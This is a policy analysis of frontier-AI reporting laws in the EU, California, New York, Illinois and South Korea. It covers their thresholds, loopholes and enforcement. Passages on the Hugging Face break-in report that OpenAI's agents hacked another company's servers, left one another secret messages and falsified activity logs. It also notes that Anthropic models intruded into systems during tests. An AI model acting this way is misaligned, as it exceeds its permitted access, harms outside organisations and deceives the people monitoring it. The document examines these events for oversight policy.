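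In August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Article 55 still binds Meta if it has a model in the category. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and should expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

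Companies use EU SEND, a secure platform, to submit notices, requests for reassessment, incident reports, frameworks, Model Reports and non-signatories' explanations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act regulates only models that reach the EU market. However, Article 52 requires notice of models that do not exist yet.

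The Commission reconciles the two by looking at the company's plans. It expects a notice from companies that are training, or plan to train, a large model "with a view to placing the model on the market". The planned release brings the model under the Act, so the duty to notify applies before the model is released.

The notification duty works for a model on its way to customers. It is less clear whether it applies to a Californian company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP purely to speed up its own research and has no plans to offer it in Europe. The company could argue that it is not a provider. The strongest counterargument comes from the Act's introductory recitals, which exempt models that companies use only for internal processes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points out that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk.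 But the company might well win, because recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties by themselves.

The company's position would be weaker if the model contributed to its products. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to supplying its customers. A model that wrote most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might qualify. No court has ruled on how essential the model would have to be.

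This uncertainty matters because a company's most capable model is often one it has not released. A model used only internally can still be dangerous, since someone could steal it or it could act against its instructions. Article 55 mentions risks from development, but it applies only to models that the Act covers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

A company that was training a large model on August 2, 2025, and planned to release it was supposed to notify the Commission by August 16. If it failed to do so, the Commission could designate the model but could not impose a fine during the first year. Companies whose models were already on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

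Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order safety measures or a recall, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials may use these powers. They can ask for access to a model's weights and source code, and for every level of access the company gives its own employees. They can make the company switch off logging so that it cannot see what they are testing. They can also appoint outside experts, after checking who has paid them in the previous 12 months. Officials must give the company at least 21 days to answer their preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

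The regulation also lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. To do so, the Commission must show a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This power makes the system closer to licensing than the word "notification" suggests. But a company that has met all its obligations can still release a dangerous model without asking permission, because the Commission can't impose these measures without an apparent breach.

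Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. There was no public sign of a fine by early December.

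The Digital Omnibus, which EU lawmakers adopted in May 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but the official text shows no changes to the notification duty or the rest of Articles 51 and 52. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but no official list seems to have been published by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a particular company has notified the Commission, which makes it hard to judge how well the duty works.

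General-purpose models also lack harmonised standards, the technical standards that companies can follow to be legally presumed compliant. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write them. Companies can follow the Code instead, but doing so does not bring the same legal presumption.

The AI Office may also be understaffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

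Some of that pressure came from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). His complaint concerns the incident trigger in Article 55 rather than the capability trigger in Article 52. It is not certain that OpenAI broke the rule, because the guidelines cover serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" and the computers belonged to Hugging Face. But EU officials had evidently not built the close contact with developers that the guidelines describe.

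### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Compute overestimates some models' capabilities and underestimates others'. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and the number has surely grown since. Many of them are no longer close to the frontier, yet the Act presumes that each one matches the most advanced models until its provider shows otherwise.

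Missing a dangerous model is a worse error. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate held, an ability that required 10^25 FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would require a little under 10^24 by the end of 2026.

China's DeepSeek had already shown how capable a model below the threshold could be. Its V3 model of December 2024 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of the time, on many mathematics and coding tests. The compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the EU total, but R1 was very probably still below the threshold of 10^25.

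*Distillation*, in which a smaller model is trained on the output of a larger one, widens the gap. Suppose a developer has a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer uses it to generate 1 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher does not count, so the student's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student may have many of the teacher's abilities without the developer having to notify anyone about it.

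If the same company made both models, the Commission might treat the student as a later stage of the teacher, which the company would already have reported. This approach would not cover a student that a rival had trained on the teacher's answers.

Supporters of the threshold can reasonably reply that a company knows its compute before training, when there is no model to test. It can also calculate the figure without deciding which abilities are dangerous or how hard to look for them. For the largest models, the result is difficult to dispute. The Commission allows an error of 30%, and companies can argue over what to include, but no reasonable accounting would bring a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP below the threshold of 10^25, which is fifty times smaller.

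This reply is convincing for frontier models, where the most alarming abilities have usually appeared first. It doesn't address a small model that catches up a year later. That model may surprise governments less, since they have already seen its abilities in a larger one, but it could be more dangerous in practice if its developer publishes the weights. The Commission can bring it under the rules only by designating it, and would have to find it without a notice from the developer.

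Part of the problem is that the AI Act uses the same threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to trigger both the notice and the duties to carry out evaluations, assess risks and maintain strong security. A notice with a compute estimate costs a company almost nothing, so it would be reasonable to collect notices on many models that turn out to be harmless. The other duties are expensive, and there is a better case for limiting them to fewer models. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets separate thresholds for Schedule 2 plants, and the threshold for inspecting them is ten times higher than the threshold for declaring them.

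The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. It would do so through a *delegated act*, a regulation that the Commission writes and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July 2026. The Commission's research centre published six reports in October 2025 on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds and one on safety benchmarks, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

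Raising the compute threshold would exempt more ordinary models but miss more efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Adding benchmarks looks more promising, because developers would then have to give notice within two weeks of a test in which a small model scored high enough. The compute threshold would still be useful because, unlike benchmarks, it can be applied before training.

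## California's SB 53

The EU's notice gives officials an estimate of a model's training compute but no information about what the model can do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closer to providing that information, because it requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they have made of the risks of using their models internally. They don't have to tell the state that they are training a large model, and most of what they must disclose goes to the public, often on the day of release.

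Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 has the same limitation. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

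### Who the law covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left open whether developers should add these together.

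Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A company that downloads and slightly adjusts someone else's frontier model is probably not one, because the definition depends on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use.

The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In July 2025 the bill set this threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. Such a start-up would have to publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the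 law's fines apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not be fined for breaking these rules.

*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

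- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

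Under the definition, helping a person build a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition might therefore exclude an attack on a power grid in which a model guided a criminal gang but the gang directed every step, however much damage resulted.

### Publishing risks and reporting them to the state

| Document | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Deadline |
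|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | The public | By the day of release |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days after discovery |

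If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Unlike the internal-use summary, which is a notice to government, the transparency report is a public document that a developer issues when it releases a new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its own safety framework. It can put all of this in a *system card*, the document that developers usually publish alongside a model to describe its testing and safeguards.

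A release means making the model available to a third party, not counting outside testers. A model that stays inside the company therefore never requires a transparency report.

The internal-use summary covers those models. Section 22757.12(d), reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models inside the company. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells OES in writing.

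Suppose a developer sends its summaries at the end of each quarter. On January 20, its staff discover that a new model, which they already use to write code, can break into well-defended networks. The state may not hear about this until March 31, ten weeks later. If the developer releases the model on February 15, the public system card will come out more than six weeks before the confidential summary. A cautious company might write sooner because the law calls for "written updates, as appropriate", but the law sets no deadline for reporting an alarming test result.

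The word "any" also leaves the developer considerable control over what the state learns. A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework. But the law does not specify how often to make these assessments or which tests to run, so a company that made few assessments would have little to summarise.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would have created an explicit capability trigger by requiring developers to disclose when a model exceeded their capability thresholds, although each developer would still have chosen its own thresholds. According to the committee's later analysis, amendments made by September also removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure and made them confidential to OES.

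### Confidentiality, penalties and whistleblowers

Developers file their summaries through a secure portal run by the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

The law is much less specific about what OES should do with the internal-use summaries. It requires OES to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. The provision that lets OES share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government doesn't mention the summaries either. If a summary revealed that a model could attack hospitals, OES would have to work out for itself whether it was allowed to warn them. SB 53 gives OES no power to demand the full assessment,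 test the model or delay a release.

Developers can redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban probably also covers the confidential summaries, since it is not limited to published statements. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

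A large developer that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the September committee analysis. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, which for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be at most 0.005% of that revenue per violation. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of annual revenue.

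SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

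Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection, for instance by excluding contractors. The criticism is fair, although "illusion" overstates it, because excluded employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. But an engineer outside the safety team who notices that a new model can break into hardened systems may have no violation to report, because building such a model is legal.

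### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Midas Project's complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a system card in early February 2026. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports some of the card's findings, which show what the summaries SB 53 requires look like in practice.

OpenAI assessed the model's cyber abilities and its long-range autonomy, or ability to work independently for long periods. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". The company's tests did not find long-range autonomy, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The card also explained why OpenAI had not applied certain extra safeguards.

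The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about those safeguards. OpenAI's framework required special protections for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these protections, breaching its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

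OpenAI's reading is sensible as policy, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything, but it is weaker as a defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The law's good-faith exemption applies only to statements, so a company that sincerely misread its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it. If the clarification changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

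The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there was no public sign of a penalty by early December. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers this summer. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of OES said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state under SB 53.

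SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: injury or death after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

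The text of SB 53 does not clearly exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, though KQED says it does so expressly. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The state could still reasonably have decided that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But Snow spoke before METR published its report in late August, and OpenAI's witness at the same hearing declined to classify the incident while the company's investigation continued. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation of the hack.

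OpenAI had also noticed irregular activity in May, two months before it made the break-in public. It could have mentioned this in a summary of internal-use risks at the end of June, if it had assessed the activity as a catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot find out whether it did.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not have required a company to report a model that was merely capable of such a break-in.

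### Putting the law into practice

OES does not appear to have published how many internal-use summaries it has received. From January 1, 2027, it must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the companies' names removed. SB 53 does not require a similar report on the summaries, so the public may never learn how many OES received.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the transcript in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The documents that could settle the question are confidential, though OpenAI, for one, has said publicly that it complies. Bauer-Kahan also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the compute threshold, she may have been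 wrong, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released seven months before Newsom signed the law, exceeded it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, examines the choices California still has to make, including which companies SB 53 should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. It describes the law's approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check what they say. One of the report's writers has since moved to OES, another to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, all organisations the report concerns.

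At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic asked whether the compute threshold should be lower, because less capable models were now doing dangerous things too. Anthropic's own models had got into three organisations' systems during tests, and she described one of the models involved as "non frontier". California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about one ambiguous passage in a framework, and a more detailed framework might have prevented it. OES also needs staff who can tell a worrying summary from a routine one.

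The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says the state must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and build its capacity to evaluate AI. Building that capacity seems more urgent for early warning, because SB 53 relies on what developers report and gives officials few means to verify it.

### Developers choose their own thresholds

Under SB 53, each large developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the bill prescribed no specific standards for the disclosures. A developer could set its thresholds so high that no model reached them. It could also raise a threshold that a new model was about to cross, then wait up to 30 days before publishing the change and its reasons. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*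 (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough.

The law's defenders answer that nobody yet knows the right thresholds. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, value the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for later rules. Publication also lets outsiders see when a company's thresholds are laxer than its rivals'.

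This was a good reason to start with transparency in 2025 but is a weaker reason to stop there, and California's government now wants to go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended that California set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposed wider incident reporting and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to build its own successors. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. In early December, Bonta and a state senator announced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator,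 introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The report's recommendations are not yet law, so developers still choose their own thresholds.

### Free speech

The encryption lawsuits did not settle how far the government can compel developers to make statements about their products, but more recent cases address closer questions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for the social network X in its challenge to a state content moderation law that made large platforms report whether and how they defined terms such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the law was probably unconstitutional because it compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects. Weeks earlier, the same court had ruled against a requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

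An AI developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to give an opinion on whether its product might kill people. California can reply that the law concerns product hazards, not views on lawful speech. That reply works for test results, but the law is most vulnerable to the developer's argument when the statement is that a model poses a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths, because that is closer to an opinion.

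SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, which critics consider its main weakness. This freedom helps defend the law against the claim that the state is imposing a point of view, because each developer describes its own practices in its own terms. Baseline standards set by the state could weaken that defence, although a score on a required test would still be a fact.

President Trump gave the objection some official support in December 2025, when he signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. No court seems to have ruled on SB 53 by early December 2026.

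### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Supporters of *pre-emption* want Congress to replace state AI rules with a single national standard. Companies would have one set of duties, and reports about cyberweapons or pathogens would go to agencies with the expertise and security clearances to deal with them. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047, because he believed AI was better regulated at the federal level.

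But there was still no comprehensive federal AI law when Khanna said this in September 2026, and displacing SB 53 without a replacement would leave the state with no regular reports. The Carnegie report adds that California's experience can give Congress evidence for a better law. Still, there is a strong case for sending this kind of information to a national recipient, since a state emergency office can do little about a model that threatens the whole country.

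The December 2025 executive order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress could pre-empt state laws by passing a bill, and AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026) describes federal proposals from spring 2026 that include pre-emption provisions. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. That option does not cover the internal-use summaries, which large developers must keep sending to OES unless Congress or a court intervenes.

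## New York, Illinois and South Korea

From January 1, 2027, large AI developers will have to send New York and Illinois the kind of confidential risk summary they already send California. Both states borrowed most of the text of California's SB 53, but New York gives officials more freedom to use what they learn, and Illinois requires developers to hire an outside auditor. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, uses nearly the same compute threshold and requires companies to submit the results of their safety work to a government ministry.

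### New York's original act

New York's legislature first passed a much stronger law than the one that will take effect. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before deploying such a model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Officials could ask for a fuller copy, redacted only where federal law required it.

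The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from crimes a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The developer also had to record its test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. But it kept those records itself, so officials would have known how the developer tested its model but not necessarily the results.

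Besides requiring notification, the original act prohibited any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers did not need advance approval, but the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and for fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Deployment included a company's own use of a model for anything except development, testing or legal compliance, so the protocol had to be ready before employees used the model for marketing, for example, even if the company never released it to customers.

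The original act also covered distillation, which the EU's compute threshold handles badly. A smaller model trained on a frontier model's output counted as a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it to train a student with 8 × 10^24. On Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, training the student takes about 4.5 million chip-hours, which costs $9 million at $2 an hour. The act would have applied to the student even though its training took fewer than 10^25 operations.

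### The amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments, which replaced the whole text, on March 27, 2026. They dropped the ban on unreasonably risky deployments and the rule on distilled models, and cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

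The amended act closely follows California's law. The two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A large developer is now one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, whereas the original act defined large developers by their spending on compute. A start-up that had spent $300 million on training frontier models but earned $100 million would have counted as a large developer under the original act but does not under the amended one.

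The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to summarise any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send the summary every three months to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The office can agree to a different schedule.

Unlike California's law, the act expressly lets officials share these summaries with other government bodies, such as the health department. Officials must also consider sending them to the Attorney General.

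The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. It could, for instance, require developers to report an alarming test result within days, which neither California's law nor the amended act does. This power could be the most useful part of the law for early warning, though companies might challenge a rule that went far beyond the law's text.

Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but nothing about its models. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and the office can fine it $1,000 a day for not filing. This resembles licensing, but the act states no grounds for the office to refuse a complete statement. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will know which developers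 consider themselves subject to the law.

The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company that trained a model in California and used it only there could argue that it did not have to give New York an internal-use summary. That argument would be much harder to make once the company released the model or let staff in a New York office work with it.

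The new office, DIGIT, opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law and said hiring was under way. DIGIT had made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). DIGIT may therefore have few people to read the first summaries when they arrive in early 2027.

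### Illinois requires an outside audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. It uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers send the summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, again every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify.

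Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party with technical expertise in AI safety to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency and summaries. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

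Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The original RAISE Act gave officials much better access to a company's safety protocol.

Such an audit could have helped resolve the dispute between OpenAI and a watchdog group over whether the company had followed its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would have had to report and explain any material departure. But auditors check compliance, and the act lets developers choose their own capability thresholds, as California's law does, so a company with very lax thresholds could pass every year. The audit is also too slow to give early warning, since the report may come many months after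 a developer discovers a dangerous ability.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the safety framework publication and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act sets no later date for the transparency reports or the internal-use summaries, so those duties apparently start in 2027. Illinois and New York both require large developers to file a disclosure statement, which they must renew every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Both states charge the developers for the cost of running the system.

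### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law covers "high-performance" AI, content made by generative AI, and "high-impact" AI, which roughly means systems used in sensitive areas. Only the rules for high-performance AI depend on compute. The act's implementing decree applies them to systems trained with at least 10^26 cumulative FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government chose the figure partly because the United States had used it.

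A model that crosses the compute threshold may still fall outside South Korea's safety rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the ministry drafted a separate safety notice, which combines the threshold with further criteria based on risk. The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce its risks from development through use, and have a way to manage incidents. It must submit the results to the ministry within set time limits.

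South Korea's law requires the assessment itself, which closes one loophole in the American laws. Those require only summaries of whatever internal-use assessments a developer has made. However, the South Korean results go to the ministry that is also responsible for promoting the country's AI industry, and it may be reluctant to publicise a problem with a leading Korean model.

The duties already apply, but companies do not yet face fines for breaking them. In September 2025 the ministry promised to defer fines for at least a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Some commenters on the draft decree wanted the duties suspended too, but *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused. If the year runs from the day the law took effect, fines could begin on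 January 22, 2027 at the earliest.

It is unclear whether the safety duty covers any model yet. At least one model, xAI's Grok-3, has probably passed the compute threshold, but the risk criteria could exclude models above it, and the ministry does not appear to have named any model that meets all the criteria. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials called the safety duty a world first. South Korea may be the first country with such a law, but similar duties had applied in the EU since August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's.

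The think tank ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises the compute threshold as blunt and says the law should judge how AI systems perform, not burden companies with paperwork about process. The objection to the threshold is reasonable, but a performance standard would require agreement on tests and scores, which is hard to reach.

In November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said it was still unclear which companies had which duties under the act (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Much of the confusion is about high-impact AI, where companies have to judge how they use a system rather than count computing operations.

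### One model and three governments

Suppose a San Francisco company that had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 has trained a model using 4 × 10^26 operations. Its engineers, including some in New York and Chicago, already use the model to write code. On January 20, 2027, testers discover that the model can break into well-defended networks. The company releases it worldwide on March 1.

| Date | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
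|---|---|---|---|
| By January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement | Disclosure statement | No filing about the model |
| By March 1, 2027 | Public transparency report with risk summaries | The same report, with machine-readable summaries | No separate release report |
| About March 31, 2027 | Confidential internal-use summary | Confidential internal-use summary | No quarterly summary |
| Other deadlines | New disclosure statement every two years | New disclosure statement every year; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Results of its risk work, within the ministry's time limits, if the model meets all the criteria |

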